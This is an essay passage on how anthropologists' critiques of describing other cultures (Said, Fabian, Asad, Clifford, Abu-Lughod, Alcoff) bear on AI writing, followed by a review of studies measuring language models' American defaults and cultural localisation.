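Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that Europeans had largely created "the Orient" through their descriptions of it, and had done so for their own use. Scholars, novelists and officials relied on one another's accounts, so each new description confirmed the earlier ones. Together, these descriptions made Asia and the Middle East look sensual, unchanging and in need of management. One of Said's examples is Gustave Flaubert's account of Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian courtesan, who never speaks for herself in it. Flaubert, a foreign man rich enough to pay her, tells his readers how she was typically Oriental.

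A writer who checked a new scene against the Western writing that Said criticized would find that it matched, and could wrongly conclude that it was accurate. This is a problem for any person or model that learns about a place mostly by reading. Critics of Said pointed out that German scholars studied the Middle East intensively while Germany ruled none of it, so empire can't explain the whole tradition. Said's argument also assumes that the descriptions misrepresented real people, but he sometimes writes as if no description could be accurate.

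Johannes Fabian argued in *Time and the Other* (1983) that anthropologists distance themselves from the people they describe by how they write about time. During fieldwork, they eat, bargain and wait for buses with the people they study. But then they write that such people "are" hunters or "practise" a rite, as if nothing ever changed, or call them traditional, as if they belonged to an earlier stage of history. Fabian called this a denial of coevalness, meaning a refusal to treat them as living at the same time as the writer. The petrol pump in the Jaipur opening helps a little to avoid this, because without it and the cousin filming on a phone, the wedding could be taking place in 1900.

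People also recreate the past themselves. A groom who arrives at his wedding on a mare with a sword at his waist has chosen to look that way, and he will probably leave by car. By Fabian's argument, a writer can describe the sword but should also mention the car.

### Asad on the translator who knows better

Evans-Pritchard's idea of translating cultures received little scrutiny until the 1980s. Asad (2009) raises two difficulties with it in *The concept of cultural translation in British social anthropology*, an essay first published in 1986. One is what he calls the inequality of languages. As Gibb summarises it, some languages are weaker because the societies that speak them have less economic and political power, and because fewer people seek knowledge through them. Translation is therefore more likely to alter the weaker language than the stronger one. Venuti makes a similar complaint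 about fluent English, but Asad is concerned with translating whole ways of life as well as books.

The other difficulty is the translator's claim to find meanings that the speakers don't know about. Asad criticises the anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who had studied holy men in the mountains of Morocco. The people there said that God chose these men, but Gellner thought their neighbours in effect chose them by treating them as holy, and that the arrangement worked because nobody described it that way. Gellner also warned that a charitable translator can make any belief sound sensible. Asad replies, in a passage that BCMCR's *KEY READINGS* reproduces, that an anthropologist can't act as "translator and critic at one and the same time". He argues that such a position seems workable only because of the power behind it, and the people described don't get to contest the anthropologist's judgment.

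Pike's example shows that Asad can't be right about every hidden meaning, since linguists correctly describe rules that speakers follow without knowing them. But speakers can check a linguist's claim about *pal* and *phal* by listening to the two words, while the villagers in Morocco had no similar role in judging Gellner's claim. So Asad's argument is strongest against interpretations that nobody in the culture being described could correct.

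### An ethnography as a composed text

*Writing Culture* (Clifford and Marcus, 1986) grew out of a meeting of ten scholars in Santa Fe, New, Mexico, in April 1984 to discuss how anthropologists write. The collection treats ethnographies as things people make. In his introduction, James Clifford calls them fictions, in the older sense of something fashioned, but with a hint of something made up. Ethnographers choose what to quote and which voices to leave out, and they follow the conventions of a genre and a profession, so their accounts are "partial" in both senses, incomplete and committed to a side.

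Clifford tells the story of a Cree hunter who came to Montreal to testify about his hunting lands, which a hydroelectric scheme threatened. When asked to take the oath, he hesitated and said he wasn't sure he could tell the truth: "I can only tell what I know."

Another of Clifford's examples suggests that a complete account may be the wrong goal. The anthropologist Richard Price studied the Saramaka of Suriname, a Maroon people descended from Africans who had escaped slavery. Their elders pass on the history of that struggle before dawn, in fragments, and tell a younger relative only slightly more than they think he already knows. A Saramaka folktale teaches that one must never reveal all one knows. Price published what he had learned as fragments, without filling the gaps. Rendering this history on Saramaka terms partly means leaving things out, which is hard for a writer and harder for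 a model, because models readily fill in whatever a prompt leaves open.

In his essay for the same book, Vincent Crapanzano criticizes Geertz's account of the Balinese cockfight for telling readers what the Balinese feel at the ringside while hardly quoting any particular Balinese man. The criticism is fair. Geertz's reading may be correct, but readers cannot tell which parts came from the Balinese and which from Geertz.

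Knowing that an account is partial doesn't make it impossible to know anything about other people. Clifford therefore rejects the conclusion some readers drew from such essays, that ethnography is only literature. Mutman makes the opposite criticism in *Writing culture*, that ethnographers who work this way never question whether outsiders should have access to a culture at all, and keep demanding that other people speak up.

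### Abu-Lughod against "a culture"

Lila Abu-Lughod, a Palestinian-American anthropologist, objects to the idea of "a culture" itself, whereas the critics so far accept that there are cultures and worry about who describes them. She began fieldwork in 1978 with the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin people in Egypt's Western Desert (Sheedy, 2023, *Lila Abu-Lughod*). She also revised a Spanish translation of her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture" (Abu-Lughod, 2012, *Escribir contra la cultura*).

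Abu-Lughod begins with people whom *Writing Culture* left out, among them "halfies", whose identity is mixed because of migration, foreign schooling or parentage. The user in Ohio with grandparents in Jaipur is a halfie. A halfie who studies a parent's community can't treat its members simply as others, and some of those members will read the result. Most anthropologists don't face this, she argues, because their discipline developed as the study of non-Western others by a Western self, and the word "culture" marks the distinction between the two.

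She grants that "culture" improved on the older idea of "race", because people learn a culture and can change it, and because it allows for many cultures instead of only civilisation and barbarism. In practice, she argues, the concept still treats differences as fixed. It makes members of a culture look alike, their beliefs look consistent and their lives look timeless. It also makes them look separate from the people who describe them, who are usually more powerful, and she suspects that such separation always implies a ranking. Praising spiritual India over the materialist West doesn't help, because it reverses the ranking but keeps the division.

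When anthropologists merge what several people told them and write that "the Bedouin" believe this or do that, they leave out people's quarrels, doubts and changes of mind. Among the Awlad 'Ali, Lila Abu-Lughod found that the same individuals spoke of honour and modesty in some settings and recited poems of vulnerability and attachment in others. They might explain one accidental death by stupidity, a relative's actions, the evil eye, fate or the will of God. Men and women also spoke about death differently, and the difference helped to justify men's power. Anyone asking for a description of death "on Bedouin terms" would have to specify whose terms, and on which occasion.

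Abu-Lughod suggests three ways to write differently. Anthropologists can study what people do and how they argue, without assuming that it all fits together. They can trace connections, such as trade, media, migration and the history that brought the anthropologist there. And they can write what she calls ethnographies of the particular. For example, she would describe how one man and his three wives, whom she had known for a decade, live with their arrangement, including what they remember and dispute, rather than state that a people is polygamous. She offers such narratives as a complement to other kinds of anthropology. In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, she shows how people outside universities generalise, placing neat icons like "the Muslim woman" over a messy history and using them to justify a war in Afghanistan.

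If she is right, the instruction to render Jaipur "on its own terms" is not quite coherent. Meera's mother, her uncle, the boys waiting for the kachoris and whoever washes the dishes may have different ideas of what the evening is about. A writer who gives the culture's view has picked one of their views, probably that of somebody senior and well off.

Her remedy has difficulties too. Readers who know only one story about Jaipur may assume Meera represents all its brides. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, describe how listeners treat a member of a subordinated group as its spokesperson even when that person disclaims the role, and Meera, as a fictional character, can't disclaim it. Particular stories also rely on generalisations, since readers can't tell whether the uncle is unusually touchy unless they know roughly how late a baraat tends to be. And some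 groups need to present a shared way of life, as the Cree hunter did in court.

Abu-Lughod knew the man and his wives, whereas a model asked for a short story has nobody in Jaipur to draw on and must invent a family from patterns in text. Making the family quarrel would help, but adding names and grievances to stereotyped characters doesn't base them on real people.

### Alcoff on speaking for others

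In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff rejects silence as a general rule for outsiders, even if every outside description is partial and somewhat presumptuous. One of her cases concerns Anne Cameron, a white Canadian who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a 1988 book fair in Montreal, Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard. She agreed, without anyone having to show that the books were inaccurate or that she meant harm.

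Alcoff still allows speaking for others, but she proposes that would-be speakers examine four things: their urge to speak, which may be a wish to be in charge; how their own position affects what their words will mean to listeners; whether they are answerable for what they say; and the likely effects of their words. The last matters most. Speaking for others is defensible when it improves their situation, including their chances of speaking for themselves, and an outsider can sometimes achieve this. Philosophy Talk's *Who Made You Spokesperson?* gives the example of Bono, the Irish singer, who helped persuade the George W. Bush administration to fund AIDS programmes in Africa when it wasn't listening to people in the countries concerned.

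Silence fails the same test when it leaves a harmful situation unchanged. Alcoff also argues that people can't avoid the problem by speaking only for themselves, because what they say about their own lives still affects how others see and treat people unlike them. The wedding with the limo and the maid of honor is an attempt to avoid the problem in this way. It makes no disputable claims about Rajasthan, but a reader who asked for a wedding in Jaipur learns that "a wedding" means the kind shown in American films.

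Her checks work better for advocates than for storytellers, because the effects of a single story are nearly impossible to trace. They also assume that the speaker can take responsibility for what they say. A model can't do that as Cameron did, so the responsibility falls on its developer and whoever publishes the text.

### What outside description is still for

Anthropologists need terms other than people's own to compare two societies or to report that people are mistaken about themselves, although these criticisms can seem to rule out any description except by insiders in their own words. In Kerala, in south India, farmers told the American anthropologist Marvin Harris that they would never shorten the life of a calf, but male calves were dying at nearly twice the rate of females, in a region with little use for male cattle. The farmers were sincere, but an ethnography based only on their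 account would have left out the higher death rate among male calves.

Insiders also criticise one another. Suppose that Meera's parents give the groom's family a car. They may well call it a gift, but under Indian law it may count as dowry, which has been illegal since 1961, and Meera's cousin may see it that way too. A writer who accepts "gift" out of respect for the culture sides with the parents against other Indians. Indians themselves object to dowry, so respect for the culture is no reason to leave the objection out.

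None of the critics needs the extreme position. Said had his own account of the people whom Orientalists misdescribed, and Abu-Lughod writes ethnography. They object to descriptions that their subjects can't answer. This objection still allows much comparison and criticism, though it makes both slower.

### Thick description without fieldwork

Two recent papers apply Geertz's ideas to AI. Kommers and colleagues complain that large organisations see people mainly through numbers. A music service can count clicks, but it can't tell whether someone is listening at work or with friends. Until recently, only human experts could write thick descriptions, and there were never enough experts. They propose that language models do part of this work, as "cultural critics at scale".

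Kommers and colleagues' most concrete plan builds on qualitative coding, in which social scientists write rules for spotting something in a text and use them to score each text. A rule might describe how people punctuate when enraged, with scores from 0 for absent to 3 for strong. A model would write suitable rules for each new situation and apply them, and professional qualitative coders would check a sample. Kommers and colleagues want such systems to keep conflicting interpretations and to combine lived experience with critical distance.

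This is only a proposal, and the paper treats the quality of models' thick descriptions as an open question. The most encouraging evidence it cites is that language models can help identify dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most listeners but carry a nastier message for some. A dog whistle is much like Ryle's wink, so a system that catches one is doing more than recording surface behavior. But the coding plan ends in a number between 0 and 3, which is again a thin description. Kommers and colleagues also warn that such a system might impose one cultural standard while making it harder to notice, and that a government could use a successful one to search for dissent.

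Schmer-Galunder is warier of technical fixes, and compares AI developers to the anthropologists of 1920, who were confident in their methods and largely unaware of how their classifications affected people. The paper uses seven anthropological concepts, including thick description, to criticise "thin alignment", in which developers optimise a system for behavioural signals stripped of context. "Thick alignment" would treat values as emerging in social life, give affected communities more authority over interpretation, protect what resists optimisation, and extend accountability across generations. These are directions more than methods, and the paper calls fieldwork an "impractical" alternative. It also makes the kind of generalisation Abu-Lughod distrusts when it explains how "the Araweté", a people of the Brazilian Amazon, understand persons.

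Thick description doesn't require fieldwork. The historian Robert Darnton wrote a celebrated one about Paris printers' apprentices who massacred cats in the 1730s, using only documents. Geertz's theory also gives some reason to hope that models can do it, because it places meaning in public codes rather than private feelings, and people write a great deal about those codes. Given a guest's long account of a real wedding in Jaipur, a model might explain quite well why the uncle was cross.

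Darnton, however, had an account by a man who had worked in the shop, and other historians could read it and dispute his interpretation. An anthropologist in the field can also ask the boy whether he winked. When a model invents a wedding, there is nobody to question, and whatever the model writes next determines what the uncle's annoyance means. Fieldwork could not establish why Meera's uncle was annoyed, but people from Jaipur could still judge whether the scene is believable, as some communities already score AI images of themselves.

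## Which culture does a model assume when the prompt names none?

Many requests name no place. People who ask when the tax year ends, or which number to ring in an emergency, usually mean the country where they live and leave it out because it seems obvious. The model must then pick a country, list several or ask. Because these questions concern only the user's own culture, the answers show fairly directly whether a model follows that culture or its home culture. The answers are also factual, which makes them easier to score than a story about a wedding in Jaipur.

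### Forty-four questions without a country

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a test with 44 such questions, on subjects such as the emergency number, the legal drinking age, the shape of a stop sign, the days of the weekend and the date when the constitution was signed. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. This produced 2,156 answers for 49 locales, meaning countries or regions with their own laws, measures and conventions. Some countries count twice, such as Canada, which appears under both English and French. The translators kept the wording general, so the Hebrew question about parliament avoids the word "Knesset", which would have pointed to Israel.

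The global bias score compares how often a model gives the American answer with how often that answer would be right anyway. For each question, the observed part is 1 if the response includes the American answer and 0 if it doesn't. The expected part is the share of the language's locales where the American answer happens to be correct. The score is the difference between the two averages:

B_US = P_observed(US answer) − P_expected(US answer)

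Suppose somebody asks in French for the national emergency number. LocQA has seven French-speaking locales. Canada uses 911, and we can assume for simplicity that the other six don't. The expected part is 1/7, about 0.14. A response of "112" scores 0 − 0.14 = −0.14, and "911" scores 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. A model that answered for one of the seven places at random would give 911 a seventh of the time, so its scores would average zero. Some questions can't reveal any bias. If somebody asks in Japanese for the days of the weekend, "Saturday and Sunday" scores 1 − 1 = 0, because Japan and the United States have the same weekend.

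Nothing else in the response affects the score. "112 in France, 911 in Canada" also scores 0.86, although someone in Lyon would know which number to call.

### What the models answered

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer would have been correct 26% of the time, but it appeared in 50% of responses. The average bias was therefore 0.24, and individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A model can also score low by giving few usable answers, and the automatic grader found no usable answer in 18.2% of responses. The ranking of the models changed little when those responses were excluded.

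The American answers did different amounts of damage:

| Type | What the response does | Average share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about the phone code gets +82, but also +1 |
| Selection | Prefers the American answer where it is right for only some speakers of the language | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets 911, which is wrong in Spain |
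| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | A question in French about the constitution gets the American date, 17 September 1787 |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the United States | 1.4% | A question about Spanish verbs gets a comparison with English |

The rise from 26% to 50% overstates how often the models misled anyone, because intrusion, in which an answer brings in an extra country, mostly wastes the reader's time rather than misinforming them as erasure does. But the extra country still tends to be the United States, even when the user is a Korean speaker who never mentioned it.

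The American default was strongest for questions about the state and its infrastructure (0.30) and weakest for law (0.05) and for leisure and culture (0.07). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the default does not extend to culturally grounded topics. That conclusion seems too strong, because the leisure and culture group contains only three questions, one each on football, family size and the retirement age.

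### Large countries crowd out small ones

A model that doesn't default to the United States may still answer for the wrong country, since many countries share a language. LocQA's regional bias score is a country's share of a model's answers divided by its share of the answers in the dataset, so a score of 1 is neutral. In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they under-represented Australia and New Zealand.

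The number of speakers explains part of this. Its logarithm accounts for 41% of the variation between locales, and each tenfold increase in speakers goes with a score about 0.19 higher. But the Democratic Republic of Congo is under-represented despite having tens of millions of French speakers. How much a country's people publish online might explain the difference, but the study didn't test this.

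LocQA leaves out some of the people most affected. It includes India only under Hindi, because few Indians speak English as their first language, so it can't measure how models answer a user in Madurai who asks in English.

### English questions and Chinese questions

When a model lists several countries, we can't tell which one it would choose if it could give only one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) made seven models choose one country. Each model received 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Chat). An annotator read all 2,520 responses without knowing which model had written them and recorded the country whose rules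 each one used.

Without further instructions, the models often answered the English prompts in general terms or compared countries. When told to give a single answer, they used American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models leaned the same way. Chinese companies' models also tended to assume American law for English prompts, so the culture a model assumes seems to depend more on the language of the conversation than on where its developer is based.

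A prompt's language is a poor guide to which country's law applies. A Chinese student in Ohio who asks in Chinese about a lease could get an answer based on Chinese law. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or state which country its answer covers. Their prompts were bare noun phrases, though, and a real question would often contain more clues.

Models also default to an American perspective when answering real users' questions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had put to chatbots and evaluated how three widely used models answered such questions. An unrequested American perspective was among the four most frequent kinds of failure, and web search did not consistently improve the models' answers.

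### Working out where the user lives and ignoring it

Most conversations contain cultural cues, such as a shop, a surname or the format of a phone number. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use them. Its dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 short conversations in English with users from ten countries, each ending in a question about a picture. Most of these questions call for a unit of measurement or a currency. For example, if a user asks what temperature a thermometer shows, the model should answer "40 °C" to a French user and "104 °F" to an American. Miao and colleagues chose units because each country has a standard, which makes them safer to adapt than food or manners, where a guess about the user's background can become a stereotype.

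The conversations have six levels of cue:

1. The question alone, with no conversation before it.
2. A conversation with neutral wording, such as "an online platform".
3. A conversation that stops after one cue, such as a mention of the French shop Fnac.
4. A conversation that stops after two cues, the second perhaps a phone number in the French format.
5. The full conversation, with both cues.
6. The neutral conversation plus the sentence "I am from France".

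The models had two tasks. One was to name the user's country, and the other was to answer the question about the picture, for which the researchers checked the unit and ignored the number. An ideal model would connect the tasks like this:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) · P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, B is a possible background for the user and y is an answer. The probability that the model gives an answer is the average of that answer's probability for each background, weighted by how probable the background is given the conversation. Suppose a user who mentions Fnac is French with probability 0.9 and American with probability 0.1. If French users should always get Celsius and Americans never, the probability of answering in Celsius is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

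One cue raised the models' accuracy at naming the country from near zero to around 80%, and two cues made it almost perfect. Their accuracy on units was 30% to 60% without cues, because a model can guess a plausible unit from the picture. It rose much more slowly as cues were added and remained lower than their accuracy on countries, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. The cues were clear enough, since people who had lived in those countries chose the right unit 91% of the time from the same conversations.

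When told to work out the user's background before answering, the models chose the right unit about as often as they guessed the right country, or more often. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped less. Larger models gained more from the instruction. Qwen3-VL's written reasoning explicitly used the user's background to choose the unit in 71% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter version and 97% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

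Miao and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and only one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for quick replies. Stronger models that reason before every answer may do better without being told. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a similar gap for social norms in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. When the prompt named only a country, each model picked the documented norm from a list more reliably than it followed that norm in free writing. Among the cases each model got right in the list format, its free responses fully matched the norm 64.7% of the time for Llama, 69.3% for Gemma and 81.1% for Qwen. Multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge therefore probably overstate how well models adapt their writing.

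### American users who measure in metric

The first level of CAPRI gives the model only an English question, so the responses show its prior, meaning what it assumes before any evidence. When asked about the user's country, the models most often refused to answer. When they named a country, it was most often the United States, and Qwen3-VL 32B named it 94% of the time. Yet they mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use for temperatures, distances or speeds. For prices, however, they nearly always chose dollars.

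By the formula, a model that assumes nearly every user is American should nearly always answer in Fahrenheit. These models evidently don't choose the unit that way. They seem to guess the user's country and choose the temperature unit separately, associating English conversations with Americans but temperatures with Celsius, which most of the world uses.

Word frequency explains only some of these preferences. In a large collection of web text, Miao and colleagues found about 113 million mentions of "USD", roughly twice as many as for all the other tested currencies combined, which fits the models' preference for dollars. The models also preferred metric units for temperature, distance and speed. About 60% of the temperature and distance units in the text were metric, but about 70% of the speed units were imperial.

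A model's default culture may differ from one detail to the next. A wedding story could have an American maid of honor and a temperature in Celsius. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that when prompts left the culture open, responses from Google's Gemma 2 9B most closely matched the United States 33.1% of the time and Britain 26.9%, so "Anglophone" might describe that default better than "American". *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that when no culture was named, models' metaphors for death were closer to their American metaphors than to their Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Their metaphors for family showed no such lean, and those for success were closer to their Japanese metaphors than to their American ones.

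CAPRI also includes vaguer expressions, such as "afternoon" and "evening", either of which might describe 6 p.m. The models' answers varied more between countries as cues were added, but some changes had little to do with the particular country. In one set of clock pictures, adding a single country-specific cue switched Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

### Naming a culture and implying it

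A user who writes in Turkish gives a fairly strong cue about their culture without naming a country. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) compared how well models use such a cue with how well they use an explicit statement like "I live in Turkey". When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but when they asked about a pumpkin in Japan, it answered green, the colour of most pumpkins there.

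They call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. They measured it with questions that have one American answer and one local answer, such as whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. The gap is a model's accuracy when the question is in English and names the country, minus its accuracy when the question is in the local language and names no country. They tested Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with English for comparison, on Aya 8B, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemma 2 and three of Llama 3.1.

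The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version, and it reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali, even though Aya was designed to be multilingual. But the two sets of questions differ in language as well as in whether they name a country, so some of the Bengali gap may only reflect the model's poor Bengali. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions that gave no cultural context, which lowers its score but is a sensible response to being asked where a stranger lives.

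Putting a single local word, such as "borscht" or "lira", before the question worked nearly as well as naming the country. It greatly reduced the gap for every model and language, which shows that the models had the knowledge and needed only a small hint to use it.

Newer models respond less consistently to the language of the prompt. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested how far GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini lean toward individual or collective values. All three models' answers shifted considerably when the user named a country. When the user also wrote in that country's language, Claude's answers became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's didn't change significantly. Developers who use language to signal culture can't assume it will push every model in the same direction.

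### Steering a model from the inside

Naming a country works, but users often don't think of it. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore tried to produce the same effect by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on matching prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and averaged the activations for each kind at a chosen layer. The difference between the averages is a steering vector, v. While the model writes its answer, they add v to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

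h′ = h + αv

Steering narrowed the gap but did not close it. On questions about cities, Gemma chose the local answer 43% of the time when only the language implied the country, up to 80% with steering, and 100% when the prompt named the country. Steering hardly helped on CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs, where the corresponding scores were 75%, 77% and 86%. A steering vector made from questions about people's names also worked for cities and customs, and vectors made from English prompts worked in other languages.

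When each question had only two options, one of them always American, a steering vector could succeed just by pushing the model away from the American answer. So Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the test with five options from five countries. For Bangladesh, steering raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 72%, compared with 86% when the prompt named the country. For France, steering raised it only from 23% to 31%, also compared with 86%. Steering evidently does more than push the model away from the American answer, but how much more varies by country.

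### What naming a country does to variety

Veselovsky and colleagues tested longer writing by giving the models 24 open requests, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collecting 30 responses to each. They scored how similar the responses were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Naming the country raised the average similarity for every model they tested, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. The changes are small, and nobody checked whether readers would notice them. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also rated the responses as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country.

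Steering Gemma produced more varied writing than naming the country did. The judge rated the steered writing as less stereotypical in every language except French and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. But some published samples drew on the wrong country in roughly the right part of the world. When the request was for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the response attributed to the Levant. The Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in south India. *YaPO* (2026), which proposes a more selective way to steer, suggests that averaging activations may be good enough for short answers but harms long ones, which would include a wedding story.

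### Why is the default so often American?

The simplest explanation is that models are trained on more text about the United States than about other countries. The counts for "USD" and the advantage of countries with more speakers fit this explanation, but both are only correlations, and the metric speeds don't fit. A model's default also doesn't always follow its training text. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested AceGPT, a model with additional training on Arabic text, with ten questions from a survey of human values. AceGPT did not move toward Arab values, and three Qwen models trained on large amounts of Chinese text still leaned toward self-expression. The paper attributes these results mainly to the survey, which researchers usually give to models in English. But if the survey is a poor measure, these results can't rule out the training data as the cause of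 a model's default.

Transfer between languages is another possible cause. Developers train a model to represent the same content similarly in every language, so that if it learns in English what share of the human body is water, it also knows this in Korean. But the emergency number differs by country, so it should not transfer. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured this trade-off on Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They tested four methods of making the model's representations of different languages more similar, and compared each with the original model. They used one set of questions with the same answer everywhere and another with answers that depended on the country, whose name was removed from the question.

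All four methods raised the average score on the universal questions and lowered it on the local ones. The most harmful method, which trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, gained 1.9 points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. Much of the local knowledge remained in the models. A steering vector like that of Veselovsky and colleagues, added at a deeper layer than the one that helps transfer, recovered part of the loss, though it recovered less in the models with the strongest alignment between languages.

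This is the best evidence that transfer is a cause, because Han and colleagues changed the training and observed the result. But it covers only one model, and the losses are a few points. The test also accepts only the answer for Spain when a question is in Spanish, so a model that answered correctly for Mexico would lose a point. For three of the methods, the training examples were English conversations translated with Google Translate, so any American assumptions in them carried over. This makes it hard to separate the effect of transfer from the effect of American examples.

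The third candidate is instruction tuning, which follows pretraining. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after tuning, giving both versions the same three neutral example questions to keep the format the same. The tuned version had a stronger American bias in every model family, and the bias was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones. Tuning also reduced the bias toward particular countries within a language.

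Tuned models list more answers per question, presumably because raters and developers reward thoroughness, and this may explain part of the increase in American bias. The score counts any mention of the American answer, so a model can look more American just by listing more answers, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Longer lists can't explain all of the bias, because Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model can't list extra answers, and their models still picked the American or British option more often as training went on.

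Studies of other biases disagree about whether pretraining or later training matters more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between models and found that their cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) mostly stayed with the pretrained model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that bias about international conflicts arose after pretraining and that the language of the prompt could amplify it. Both findings may be right for the biases studied, but neither paper examined emergency numbers or wedding customs.

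Most likely, pretraining supplies an Anglophone default and later training often strengthens it. But none of these studies trained the same model twice with only the mix of countries changed, so nobody can say how much each stage contributes. More text about Turkey seems unlikely to be enough by itself to change this default, because the models could already answer for Turkey when the prompt included the word "lira".

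## What does a model produce when the prompt names another culture?

A user who asks for a wedding in Jaipur has told the model which culture to depict, but the model must still supply the details. It can go wrong in at least three ways. It may insert details from its home culture:

> Meera's father walked her down the aisle while the guests rose from their pews.

It may fall into exoticism, depicting the culture mainly through what strikes outsiders as traditional, colourful or strange:

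> Elephants swayed past the pink palace, and every woman in Jaipur danced barefoot to the sitar.

Or it may take an outsider stance that the user did not ask for:

> The couple then performed a ritual called the jaimala, in which, strangely enough, each hangs a garland on the other.

These faults need different remedies. The pews are a mistake, and a model that has the right facts about Hindu weddings can remove them. Checking facts helps less with the elephants, because Jaipur does have elephants and a palace. The writer has to choose more ordinary details instead, such as a petrol pump. The garlands are accurate and ordinary, so only the narrator needs to change. Most studies look for one of these faults at a time, and a model can do well on one test while failing another.

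### Beer after prayer

The best-known early test, CAMeL, looked for Western details in Arabic text. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) took Arabic posts from Twitter (now X) and replaced the dish, name or place in each with a gap. CAMeL has 250 prompts that suit only an Arab answer and 378 that would suit any culture. It also has 20,368 possible answers, such as foods, drinks, clothes and cities, in separate Arab and Western lists. One prompt mentions Islamic prayer and then going for a drink. In the Arab world that often means coffee or tea, but models suggested alcohol.

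The Cultural Bias Score compares every Western answer with every Arab answer of the same type:

CBS = (1 / (N × M)) Σ_i Σ_j 1{P(b_j | t) > P(a_i | t)}

Here t is the prompt, a_i is one of N Arab answers and b_j is one of M Western answers. The part in braces is 1 if the model gives the Western answer the higher probability, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives Arabic coffee a probability of 0.20, beer 0.10, wine 0.05 and karkadeh (hibiscus tea) 0.01. Beer and wine are each less probable than coffee but more probable than karkadeh, so the Western answer ranks higher in two of the four pairs and the score is 50%. Yet this model would write "coffee" more often than anything else. The score measures how a model ranks the answers on two lists, which isn't quite the same as what it would write.

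On the prompts that suit only Arab answers, a perfect model would score near 0%. Most models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on the neutral prompts, so the Arab context made almost no difference. Naous and colleagues call this a preference for Western answers, but the evidence for that is less clear, because a model that ignored culture altogether would score about 50%. Putting a few Arab examples before the prompt lowered the score for most models, while adding an "Arab" tag had little effect. Even models trained only on Arabic scored high. Much Arabic text is about Western subjects, and of six Arabic text collections the researchers compared, Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western.

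Naous and colleagues also asked models, in Arabic, for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The models did respond to the Arab names, but with a stereotype. Characters with Arab names were more often poor, and many of their stories opened with a birth into a poor and modest family. The word "wealthy" was more likely to appear in stories about characters with Western names.

Later work suggests that models' trouble with Arab contexts isn't only a matter of having seen too little about Arab life. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) expanded the lists to 58,086 items in both Arabic and English. The newer models in the study nearly always adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic, though they struggled with food and drink in both. One cause is that some Arabic words are ambiguous. *Makloube* is a rice dish that cooks turn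 upside down to serve, and in Arabic the word also means "flipped", whereas in English text it can only mean the dish. When asked to pick out the name in a passage, Llama 3.3 70B found Arab women's names 63% of the time in Arabic and almost always in English. Accuracy in Arabic also dropped for the words that occur most often in web text, many of which have several meanings, so training on more Arabic text might not be enough.

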